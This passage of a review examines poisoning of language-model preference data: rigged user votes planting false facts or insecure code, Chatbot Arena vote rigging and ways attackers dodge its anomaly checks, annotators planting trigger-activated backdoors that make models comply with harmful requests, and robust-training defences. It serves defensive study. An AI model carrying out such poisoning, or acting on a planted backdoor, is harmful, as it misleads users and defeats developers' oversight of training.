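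The attacks hardly changed general test scores. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the direct-access attack and 62.9% after it, and its score stayed at about 60% after the attack through votes. A developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed either attack. The researchers found the false facts because they knew which questions to ask, but a developer would have no reason to ask about a made-up animal.

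### How far the results carry

The two-option test probably overstates what the model had learned. Real users rarely ask a model to choose between two options. The paper's appendix also lists a file of invented statements for use in both training and testing, so the model may have chosen some of the false options because their wording was familiar.

The 1,800 ordinary examples were also an unusually weak stand-in for honest feedback. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so most of these examples repeated what the model had already learned, while the 200 poisoned ones contained something new. Fresh votes from honest users might change the model in more ways and reduce the attacker's influence, but no experiment tested this.

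A bigger uncertainty is whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned votes or on their share of the data. One user might supply 200 votes, but those would make up 0.02% of a training set of a million, the size Meta used to predict heart reactions. An attacker who needed 10% of the data would have to add about 111,000 votes to a million honest ones.

Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They reason that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary examples mostly concern other things and do not cancel that push. In the July 2025 version, 1,000 poisoned examples succeeded 85% of the time alongside 2,000 ordinary ones and 73% of the time alongside 10,000, even though the poisoned share fell from 33% to 9%. This supports their argument within that range, but 9% is hundreds of times the share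 that 200 votes would have in the larger product.

The revised version gives the same 73% for a ratio of one poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones, which would mean 100 poisoned examples instead of 1,000. If the revised version is correct, the case that a small number of votes is enough is much stronger, but nobody should rely on that figure until the authors explain the discrepancy.

Commercial developers may also filter votes, train a reward model on them and combine its score with other reward signals, as OpenAI and Meta did (see the previous section). Any of these steps could weaken the attack. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate companies' private safeguards. They contacted major providers about the vulnerability and called for better auditing and cleaning of feedback, but they did not test a defence.

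### Limits on accounts and votes

A developer can make poisoning more expensive without knowing what the attacker wants to plant. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked out a cost formula for attacks on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Suppose an attack takes $N$ actions, such as votes, and each account allows $m$ of them. If an account costs $a$, an action costs $b$ and the software that identifies the unnamed models costs $d$, the total is

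$$a\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil + bN + d$$

The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. Someone poisoning user feedback doesn't need the software, because they can read the planted statement in the answer.

With a cap of five votes per account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to cast 200 poisoned votes, which would cost $80 at an invented price of $2 per account. If the attacker instead needs 10% of a dataset with a million honest votes, the same cap requires more than 22,000 accounts and about $44,000. Whether a cap of five is adequate therefore depends heavily on the unresolved question of whether an attack requires a certain number of poisoned votes or a certain share of the dataset.

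A looser cap of 200 votes per account, the same number as OpenAI's limit on prompts for InstructGPT, would let a single account supply the entire attack. A daily limit only slows the attacker down, since an account with five votes a day reaches 200 in 40 days. The developer would need to cap how many votes from each account can enter a training round, regardless of when the user cast them.

The developer can also limit prompts per account instead of votes. If the model picks the false statement 43% of the time, as GPT-5 did, the attacker needs about 465 prompts to get it 200 times. At five prompts per account, this takes more than 90 accounts. But a strict limit on prompts would drive away ordinary users, whereas the developer can apply a cap on votes later, when choosing the training data. People who vote more than five times would lose only some influence over the next model.

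None of this works if anyone can create unlimited free accounts. Huang and colleagues consider authentication the most effective way to make accounts harder to obtain, for example by linking each one to an email address, social media profile or phone number. Most honest users already have one of these, while an attacker has to obtain dozens. But people may use a service differently when they aren't anonymous, so verification could also change the feedback a developer collects from honest users.

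### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, offers the best public evidence on how such controls perform. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

Voters see the models' names only after voting, which should prevent them from favouring a particular company. But Huang and colleagues showed that the names are easy to work out. When asked who they were, models gave at least their family more than 90% of the time, although the site already discarded votes when a name appeared in the conversation. A simple program that counted the words in an answer could identify most target models with over 95% accuracy, given a suitable prompt.

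The team then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the model in fifth place up to fourth took 322 rigged votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model in the test rose four places with 381 votes. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker had to submit many prompts before the target model appeared. Taking the fifth-placed model to the top required about 206,000 prompts. This would take 2,060 accounts if each were limited to 100 prompts, compared with 32 if each were limited only to 100 votes.

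Promoting a new model is easier for an attacker, because the site shows new models more often to collect enough votes on them. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the live site in October 2024. About a fifth of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later. In their simulations on a smaller set of 55,000 votes, an attacker who controlled 10% of all votes raised each of three target models by at least four places.

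Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a target model by voting in comparisons that don't include it, votes that earlier attacks had wasted. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can shift the position of a third. For instance, if the target ranks just below model B, a vote against B helps the target. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough for a smaller improvement. In a more realistic simulation, where the attacker had to guess the names of 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

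#### How the defences performed

The researchers also simulated several defences and then let the attacker adapt:

| Defence | Effect on the original attack | How an attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice many times | Removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every comparison without the target | Vote at random in those comparisons |
| Flagging accounts whose votes differ from normal patterns | Caught attackers who voted at random | Follow the public ranking when the target is absent |
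| Discarding votes that contradict a clear favourite | Cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting | Accept the smaller gain |
| Refusing or discounting repeated prompts | Added an estimated $2.20 per prompt | Use a detector that works on new prompts |

To flag an account, Huang and colleagues multiply the probabilities that a normal user would cast each of its votes. They then simulate many normal users who cast the same number of votes, and flag the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated users produce a result at least as improbable. An attacker can pass this test by imitating normal users most of the time. Min and colleagues found that mixing about 20% normal votes into one of their attacks cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%.

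A site could respond by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking. An attacker who copies it will vote differently from people who judge the answers honestly, and the test can detect the difference. However, everyone else also gets a less accurate ranking, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish one.

Requiring new prompts would raise the cost of an attack from $440 on an undefended site to about $453,000 if the attacker had to train a new detector for each of the 206,000 prompts needed to reach first place, at $2.20 per prompt. But the detector that Min and colleagues built also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so the real cost could be much lower.

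#### What the site adopted

Zhao and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena defended its voting with bot checks from Cloudflare and Google, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, the removal of the most repeated prompts, and a comparison of each user's votes with historical patterns. The bot checks did not stop the researchers' automated queries. They also submitted votes by program, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

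Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the site in August 2024 and helped its developers strengthen the defences. In January 2025 they wrote that the site was adding user logins. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from about mid-2025, describes optional logins as a plan. Optional logins do little unless the site gives anonymous votes less weight, because an attacker can vote without logging in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lists no measures against rigged votes.

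LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, published its method for identifying anomalous users. Outsiders can use it to check that the site isn't discarding honest votes, but attackers can also learn which patterns to avoid.

The site told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who successfully imitated normal users would leave few signs. All the rank changes these papers report come from simulations.

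### Checking what the votes reward

A ranking site can compare a suspicious voter with honest people who judged the same models. A developer training on thumbs-up clicks can't make this comparison when the attacker invents an animal, because only the attacker votes on answers about it. But the developer can still read the prompts and answers, which show much of what the attacker is doing in the attack Hilel and colleagues describe.

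The most direct control is to exclude votes on prompts that dictate the answer. In the experiments with false facts, the model was supposed to repeat one of two sentences word for word, so a simple check for text shared between prompt and answer should find most of the poisoned examples. The check would also discard some votes from honest users who paste in text, for instance to have a paragraph corrected. This loss is acceptable because the chatbot still answers those users normally and only the training data shrinks.

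The same check would work less well for insecure code. The attacker's prompt needs to mention only one setting, and the model writes the rest of the program, so the prompt and response overlap little. A developer could instead scan highly rated code for known security flaws before training on it. This would catch a disabled certificate check but miss flaws the scanner doesn't recognise.

Developers can also hold back votes from unusual accounts until someone has examined the votes. New accounts that mostly vote on one obscure subject deserve a closer look, as do groups of accounts that send similar prompts. Spreading 200 votes over 40 accounts gets around a cap of five votes per account, but it leaves a pattern of 40 seemingly unrelated accounts voting on the same unknown animal. Developers can notice this pattern only if they have provenance records for the votes.

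Fast retraining leaves little time for these checks. When Cursor updates Composer every five hours, a vote could influence several versions of the model before anyone has reviewed the account that cast it. Removing the vote from the dataset afterwards does not remove its effect on the model, so the developer would have to retrain from an earlier version.

### When Arena votes become training data

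Someone who rigs votes on Chatbot Arena might also influence how models are trained. LMArena's earlier policy offered developers early access to data for improving their models, including up to 20% of the votes from tests of unreleased models. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena still shares conversations from such tests with the developers for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues add that researchers have used data from open voting platforms to train reward models. The policies don't specify which commercial models were trained on Arena votes, or how much weight those votes carried.

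Votes can affect a product even if nobody trains on them. Arena allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model, and a developer may release the one that voters liked best. Cohere, an AI company, analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models and concluded that private testing gave some developers an unfair advantage and encouraged them to optimise for Arena. LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions. Equal access addresses the complaint about fairness, but rigged votes could still help decide which version the public gets.

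Developers who train on this data may also be unable to apply the controls they use on their own users. Zhao and colleagues describe the record of each vote as containing the prompt, the two answers, the names of the two models and the choice. It doesn't identify the voter, so a developer with only these records cannot limit the votes from one account and has to rely on Arena's filtering.

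## Annotators who mislabel on purpose

One dishonest annotator could do more damage than one dishonest chatbot user, because a user can vote only on what the model writes, while an annotator may also write the prompts and judge hundreds of answers a week. Most research on this threat is about how many false labels an attack would take. In a 2023 experiment, about 200 labels out of 42,500 were enough to corrupt the reward model, but changing the finished language model took about 2,100. Later attacks have needed fewer, although some assume the attacker has more access than an annotator normally does.

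### Two hundred labels out of 42,500

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. Its annotators had tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers and marked the less harmful of two answers. The simulated attacker added a secret cue to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer to those prompts as the better one. If the attack works, the trained model has a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests from anyone who includes the cue.

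The researchers poisoned 212 preference pairs, or 0.5% of the data. On prompts with the cue, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters and from 76.3% to 45.1% for one with 13 billion. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher reward, so below 50% the reward model favours the harmful answer more often than the safe one. Poisoning 5% of the data lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28.2%, so poisoning 0.5% had been enough to cause about two-thirds of that drop.

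Accuracy on prompts without the cue stayed within about two points of its original level, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs would have seen nothing wrong. Filtering out harmful prompts would not have helped either, because this dataset is supposed to contain them. Gold questions would probably fail too, because the attacker can answer honestly whenever the cue is absent, and a developer who doesn't know the cue can't put it in a test question.

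The number of annotators needed to poison a given share of the data depends on the size of the workforce. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had split the labelling equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of the data. One contractor could then have poisoned 0.5% of the dataset by poisoning a fifth of their own work. Poisoning 5% would have taken two contractors who poisoned all of their work, or 50 such people in a workforce of 1,000.

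### Why the language model may escape

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train language models. At 4% poisoning, the language models still behaved safely when the cue was present. At 5%, the backdoor appeared in both sizes of language model, and it worked on harmful subjects that the poisoned examples had not covered. Training a model only to imitate the poisoned answers, without reinforcement learning, did not produce a backdoor that general.

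The gap between 0.5% and 5% arises because the attacker doesn't control the answers during reinforcement learning. The language model writes new ones, and the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model produces it. Suppose that the starting model gives a harmful answer to 1% (an invented figure) of the prompts with the cue, and that training uses each prompt once, with one answer. The poisoned reward model then gets about two harmful answers to reward with 212 such prompts, and about 21 with 2,127. A reward model's preferences can therefore be thoroughly bad and still hardly affect the model it trains.

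Giving the language model more chances should therefore help the attacker, and it did. At 3% poisoning, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts but succeeded after two, though the effect was weaker than at 5% with one pass. It also succeeded at 3% when all the poisoned prompts concerned a single harmful topic, but then it carried over poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF also resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate annotators who often disagree.

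An attacker who can also poison the example answers that the model imitates before reinforcement learning can get around this obstacle. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced refusals with harmful answers in some of the 4,500 examples that taught the models to refuse. Poisoning 90 examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the cue. Reinforcement learning with a clean reward model then brought compliance with these requests back to nearly zero.

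When the team also poisoned 5% of the preference pairs, using the same cue, the backdoor came back in all but the smallest model. Without those poisoned pairs, a developer might conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor. Poisoning only the preference pairs had almost no effect. Plausibly, the false examples make the model produce some harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model then reinforces.

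This result partly conflicts with the 2023 experiment, in which 5% was enough. Rando and Tramèr included their poisoned data in the imitation stage for simplicity, though they say the attack also works when that stage is clean. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models, which could explain the difference. Their comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because they caption the relevant chart as showing the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which they describe in the text as entirely resistant.

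InstructGPT's contractors both wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, so a dishonest one would have had access to both stages. Two attackers who each have access to one stage and don't know about each other are less dangerous. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage a different cue, neither cue had much effect after reinforcement learning.

### When preference pairs train the model directly

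DPO removes the obstacle differently. Each poisoned pair already contains a harmful answer, and training raises its probability relative to the safe answer, so the language model doesn't have to write a harmful answer first. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the same Anthropic data with three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that DPO is vulnerable when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, compared with at least 4% for RLHF.

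The lower figure depends on who chooses the pairs. The table gives results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to prompts with the cue.

| Poisoned share | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
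| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the mislabeled pairs were chosen at random, the attack needed about 4% of the data, much as it had under RLHF. The score fell from 3.43 to 2.93 between 4% and 5%, which suggests that differences of half a point may be chance. Choosing the pairs carefully made the attack more effective, because DPO gives some false labels far more weight than others. Under RLHF, by contrast, Rando and Tramèr had gained little from choosing the most harmful conversations.

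An annotator sees only their own queue of tasks and could not make this selection. The attacker in the experiment had the whole dataset and a model already trained on it. The most influential pairs also differed between models. Llama 2 shared almost none of them with the other two models, which had only 22% in common, so an attacker who practised on a public model could not rely on the same pairs working on a private one. The 0.5% figure is therefore more relevant to a contracting firm, or to an intruder with a copy of the data, than to one person with a labelling account.

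Sanderson and colleagues reached higher success rates under DPO with random pairs. On their smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs produced harmful answers to 92.8% of requests containing the cue. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples instead raised this to 100%. They describe the combined attack as splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Assuming they used all 42,537 pairs, the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on preference pairs alone needed about 640, so the advantage of attacking both stages is larger than it appears in the paper's comparison.

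In principle, a model trained with DPO can learn a poisoned preference without giving the planted answer more often, because the DPO formula compares the two answers only with each other. Suppose the model initially gives the safe answer 1% of the time and the planted answer 0.01% of the time. If training cuts these rates to 0.0001% and 0.005%, the model prefers the planted answer by 50 to 1 but gives it half as often as before. The lost probability has moved to answers outside the pair. An audit that only checks which of two answers a model prefers could therefore overstate the damage, as the two-option test probably did in the experiments with invented animals. It would still reveal that something is wrong with the labels.

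Without a cue, lowering a model's general standards is much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that attackers without one had to poison 25% of the data when they selected the pairs, to get the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. Attacks with more limited aims need less poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) got models to speak well or badly of a chosen company or group by adding pairs equal to 1–5% of the dataset. They also describe RankPoison, a 2023 attack by other researchers that flipped selected labels so that the final model wrote longer answers.

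### How the effect grows with the number of labels

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mainly DPO. In one attack, they flipped labels so that a cue would, for example, make the model less truthful. In the other, they rewrote preferred answers to mention a company or a political subject. Only people who write or edit answers can carry out the rewriting attack, since someone who just ranks them can't insert a name.

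They report a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the effect, meaning that each doubling of the rate adds about the same amount to the effect. Going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 2% to 4%, so a filter that catches half the poisoned labels undoes only the last doubling. The pattern does not hold for every measure. In the RLHF experiments, the finished model's behaviour barely changed at low rates and then shifted abruptly at around 5%.

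Larger models were not reliably safer. The next table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model mentioned the planted name when the cue was present than a clean model did, averaged over four names. The attack poisoned 3% of the data.

| Model family | Increase in mentions, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 66.9; 13B: 12.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 31.0; 14B: 78.3; 32B: 54.0 |
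| OLMo | 1B: 9.7; 7B: 15.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 2.3; 9B: 0.7 |

Results varied widely around these averages. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mentioned one planted name 96 points more often and another only 4 points more often. A developer who tests a model against one attack and sees no effect has learned little about how it would respond to another. Finding the cue and removing it from the data is not enough either, because Fu and colleagues observed that the planted behaviour could appear with cues that were not in the poisoned examples.

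### A fixed number or a fixed share

The experiments with user votes left open whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a partial, theoretical answer for DPO, using simplified models that score a response by adding up weighted features of its text. During training, each label pulls the weights in some direction. In these models, flipping a label changes its pull by an amount that stays the same throughout training and is at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the DPO penalty.

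An attacker who wants training to end at a particular target model has to cancel the pull that the original labels would exert there. If the combined pull at the target is $G$, the number of flipped labels must be at least

$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and 100,000 honest pairs each add an average of 0.02 to the pull away from the target. Then $G$ is 2,000, and the attacker must flip at least 10,000 labels, or 10% of the dataset. With a million similar pairs, the minimum is 100,000. By this reasoning, the share of labels flipped matters, so a bigger dataset is a defence. The bound is only a minimum, so an attack that reaches it may still fail.

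In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues studied attackers who add new preference pairs instead of flipping the labels on existing ones. They derived upper and lower bounds on how many pairs an attacker must add to make training produce the model the attacker wants, for both RLHF and DPO. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, their analysis shows that this number must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

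But both results concern an attacker whose target conflicts with what honest annotators taught. If no honest prompt contains the cue, honest labels may do little to counter the behaviour attached to it, and collecting more of them helps little. Hilel and colleagues expected a small number of votes to be enough for an invented animal for the same reason. So a large dataset should protect well against an attempt to make a model generally harmful, but much less well against a backdoor.

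Pathmanathan and colleagues observed that a weaker penalty (a lower $\beta$) made models easier to poison. The formula seems to imply the opposite, because each flip has less pull when $\beta$ is low. But it treats $G$ as fixed, although the honest labels also pull less when $\beta$ is low, and a weak penalty lets the model move further from its safe starting point. Developers should rely on the experimental result here rather than the formula.

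### Missing from the experiments: large models and real annotators

None of these papers tested a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the largest trained with the full RLHF process had 13 billion. Results on the effect of model size are mixed, so extrapolating in either direction is risky. In a commercial system, other reward signals could also dilute a poisoned reward model or interact with it unexpectedly, as reward signals did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

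Researchers also simulated the malicious annotators by editing public datasets that honest people had already labelled, so no attacker had to pass a screening test or pose as an honest annotator through six weeks of deliveries. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels for sabotage and that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model. They also had to use answers from Anthropic's older models. An attacker inside a live project could adapt the prompts to the model being trained, which might make the attack easier.

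The experiments also don't show how often annotators would try such an attack. A contractor whose account appears in the next section claims to have deliberately picked the worst answers, but used no cue and apparently had no larger plan. Based on the evidence above, that kind of sabotage needs far more labels than a backdoor does.

### Defences and their costs

Rando and Tramèr suggest the simplest defence, which is to have one group of people write the prompts and another judge the answers. Anthropic had not explored this because it was getting good results without it. No experiment has tested the defence, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its strength.

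Suppose that 5% of annotators collude and put the cue in every prompt they write, that the developer assigns judges at random, and that honest judges make no mistakes.

| Who judges the answers | Prompts with the cue that get a false label | Poisoned share of the dataset | Judgements per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| One other annotator | 5% | 0.25% | 1 |
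| Three others, by majority | 0.7% | 0.04% | 3 |

Separation alone cuts the poisoned share twentyfold. To get back to 5%, the group would need to control about 22% of the workforce, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. Honest judges also correctly label the other prompts that contain the cue, which teaches the reward model that the cue changes nothing.

Having a second person judge each conversation has modest drawbacks. That person has to read the conversation first and may misunderstand what the writer was trying to provoke. But the protection depends on random assignment. If a contracting firm decides who gets which task, a dishonest team could arrange to judge its own prompts. The developer would have to assign the tasks itself, or at least receive records of who wrote and who judged every pair.

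Asking three people to judge each pair is far more expensive. It triples the number of judgements, or cuts the number of different prompts to a third on the same budget. It also reduces random errors and helps identify annotators who submit false labels, because their colleagues will keep outvoting them. None of the experiments above measured how well this works against a backdoor. A sensible compromise would be to pay for extra judgements only on prompts about dangerous subjects, or on a random sample of each annotator's work.

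Training the reward model and the language model on different data is a cheaper defense. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this made their attack less effective. Their result fits the account of RLHF above, since the language model is then trained on fewer of the prompts that the attacker has prepared. The developer needs a second set of prompts, but these don't need preference labels.

Searching the labels for anomalies is a weaker option. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to detect poisoned text with methods used to find poisoned images, which look for examples that a trained model represents unusually. The methods failed to separate the poisoned text from the clean text, even when the backdoor was strong.

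#### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer can also accept that some labels are false and limit the harm they do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a version of DPO designed to withstand up to $K$ flipped labels, where the developer chooses $K$. Before training, the method scores each pair of answers by how much flipping its label would change the training, then discards the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The score doesn't depend on which answer is labeled the winner, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.

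The developer doesn't have to identify any false labels, but pays for this by losing honest ones. Let $N$ be the size of the dataset and $\delta$ the highest score among the pairs that remain. In the simplified models that the paper analyses, the poisoned labels that survive can change the average pull of training by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The paper's limit on the distortion from discarding honest data is at least $2K\delta/N$, which is the larger of the two limits when $K$ is less than half the dataset. Both limits are worst cases, but they show that the defence can do more harm than the attack it stops.

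In their experiments, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels, which they call a stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how far the resulting model departed from one trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference. When the attack hit the high-scoring pairs that the method discards, the method reduced the departure from 0.155 to 0.018, and its gentler version reduced it to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a specific target model, the best variant improved on a comparable version of DPO by only 9.3%. If fewer labels were flipped, the loss of honest data could outweigh the benefit.

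$K$ is hard to choose because a value that is too low voids the guarantee and one that is too high discards good data. Most of the tests also used simple models instead of full language models. *TPO* (2026) proposes another robust form of DPO and likewise tests it with 10–40% of the pairs flipped. A backdoor may need 5% or less, and neither method has a published test against a backdoor in a large language model. Until someone runs that test, separating writers from judges looks like a better use of effort.

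#### Rewards without preference labels

Developers can train a model without preference labels when a program can check its answers. Sanderson and colleagues discuss group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the ones that scored above the rest of the group. Because annotators supply no preferences, they cannot falsify them. The paper mentions that tampering is still possible in decentralised training, where outside computers generate some of the answers and their operators can poison them.

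Rule-checked rewards work for a mathematics problem or a program with tests. They cannot replace human judgement on whether a reply is kind or a refusal was justified, and the attacks in this section do their damage on questions like these. Nor do they protect the example answers from earlier in training. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training suppressed a backdoor from that stage, but they did not test whether rule-checked training would do the same. The checking code can also become a target. Annotators normally can't edit it, but the developer's engineers can, and one altered rule would affect every answer it scores.

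## Contractors who use AI or choose answers at random

Annotators who take shortcuts to finish sooner can spoil training data even if they have no intention of influencing the model. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These reports rely on anonymous sources and internal documents and do not show that any of this changed a model.

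### The reports and the firms' replies

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Part of their task is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, the fault in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that each contractor summarises what the user wanted and rates several versions of the answer from one to seven. The contracting firm Mercor organises the work through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

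About a week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on more internal documents and on interviews with three contractors from various OpenAI projects. Such projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, who are not allowed to use AI for their work. Some contractors review others' submissions, partly to catch people who break this rule. The ban also applies to reviewers and includes AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly.

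Reviewers may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero because their instructions describe these tools as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work submitted very quickly. They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell the person they suspect their reasons, since anyone who knows the signs can hide them.

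Two of the three contractors said that people had been let go for using AI. One of them said it happened "all the time" and that there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, but the article gives no total. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes from the project anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI gave 404 Media no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

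The contractor who admitted sabotage was a fourth source, whom Cox does not connect with OpenAI or Mercor. This person chose either a random answer or the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating results. One false vote hardly matters if hundreds of people judge the same pair of answers, but if each pair goes to only one person, the saboteur's label is the only one it gets.

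### Random, reversed and machine-made labels

Suppose that 70% of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so that A leads an even split by 20 percentage points. If a share $r$ of the annotators choose at random, or reverse their own judgement, A's expected share of the votes becomes

$$\text{random: } 0.5 + 0.2(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{reversed: } 0.5 + 0.2(1-2r)$$

If a tenth of the annotators choose at random, A gets 68% of the votes. If a tenth reverse their judgement instead, A gets 66%. Random labels waste the money spent on them, and reversed labels also cancel out honest ones.

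Buying more labels helps against both random and deliberately reversed choices, as long as honest annotators outnumber those who reverse theirs. If a fifth of the annotators choose at random, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to be as sure which answer people prefer as it would be if all annotators were honest. If a fifth reverse their choices, it needs about 2.8 times as many. Deliberate reversal is a form of poisoning, but when the false labels aren't tied to a cue, it takes far more of them than a backdoor does.

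Labels from a chatbot are a different problem because they lean consistently towards the chatbot's preferences. Suppose people split evenly between a candid answer and an agreeable one, while a chatbot picks the agreeable one 80% of the time (an invented figure). If 30% of the labels secretly come from the chatbot, the agreeable answer gets 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59% of the votes. Buying more labels from the same workforce doesn't correct this, as with any shared bias.

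Developers already use machine-made labels on purpose, and when they know which labels came from a model, they can give them less weight, compare them with human labels or throw them out. If a contractor hides the use of AI, the developer pays for human judgement and gives the labels the same weight as human ones. Hidden AI labels are especially bad in Project Lily because a reviewer who uses ChatGPT there is relying on the model to detect its own faults. The project's reviewers mark answers down for sycophancy, patronising tones and "AI-speak", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

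A contractor who pastes one of these conversations into another company's chatbot may also expose personal information to that company. OpenAI removes such information before reviewers see the conversations, but admits that some gets through.

Press coverage of AI-written feedback often mentions model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes an experiment in which each generation of a model was trained on text from the previous one. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbits. The damage was minor when the researchers kept some of the original data in the training set.

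Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thinks collapse is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data would prevent it. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports his view in a summary of *New Scientist* interviews with people who train AI models. The collapse research is about text, so it applies more to the critiques and example answers that contractors write than to their ratings. For ratings, the more realistic danger is the shift from 50% to 59%, which can happen even when most labels are human.

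### How many crowdworkers use AI

Researchers began measuring contractors' use of AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise extracts from medical research. The study had 44 workers and 16 extracts, according to Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*. The team recorded keystrokes to help detect pasted text and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

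A second study from that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But the summaries of workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A firm that enforces a ban may therefore get work that is more often human but less complete. That is a real loss for summaries, but a ban makes more sense for preference labels, where the firm wants the person's own reaction.

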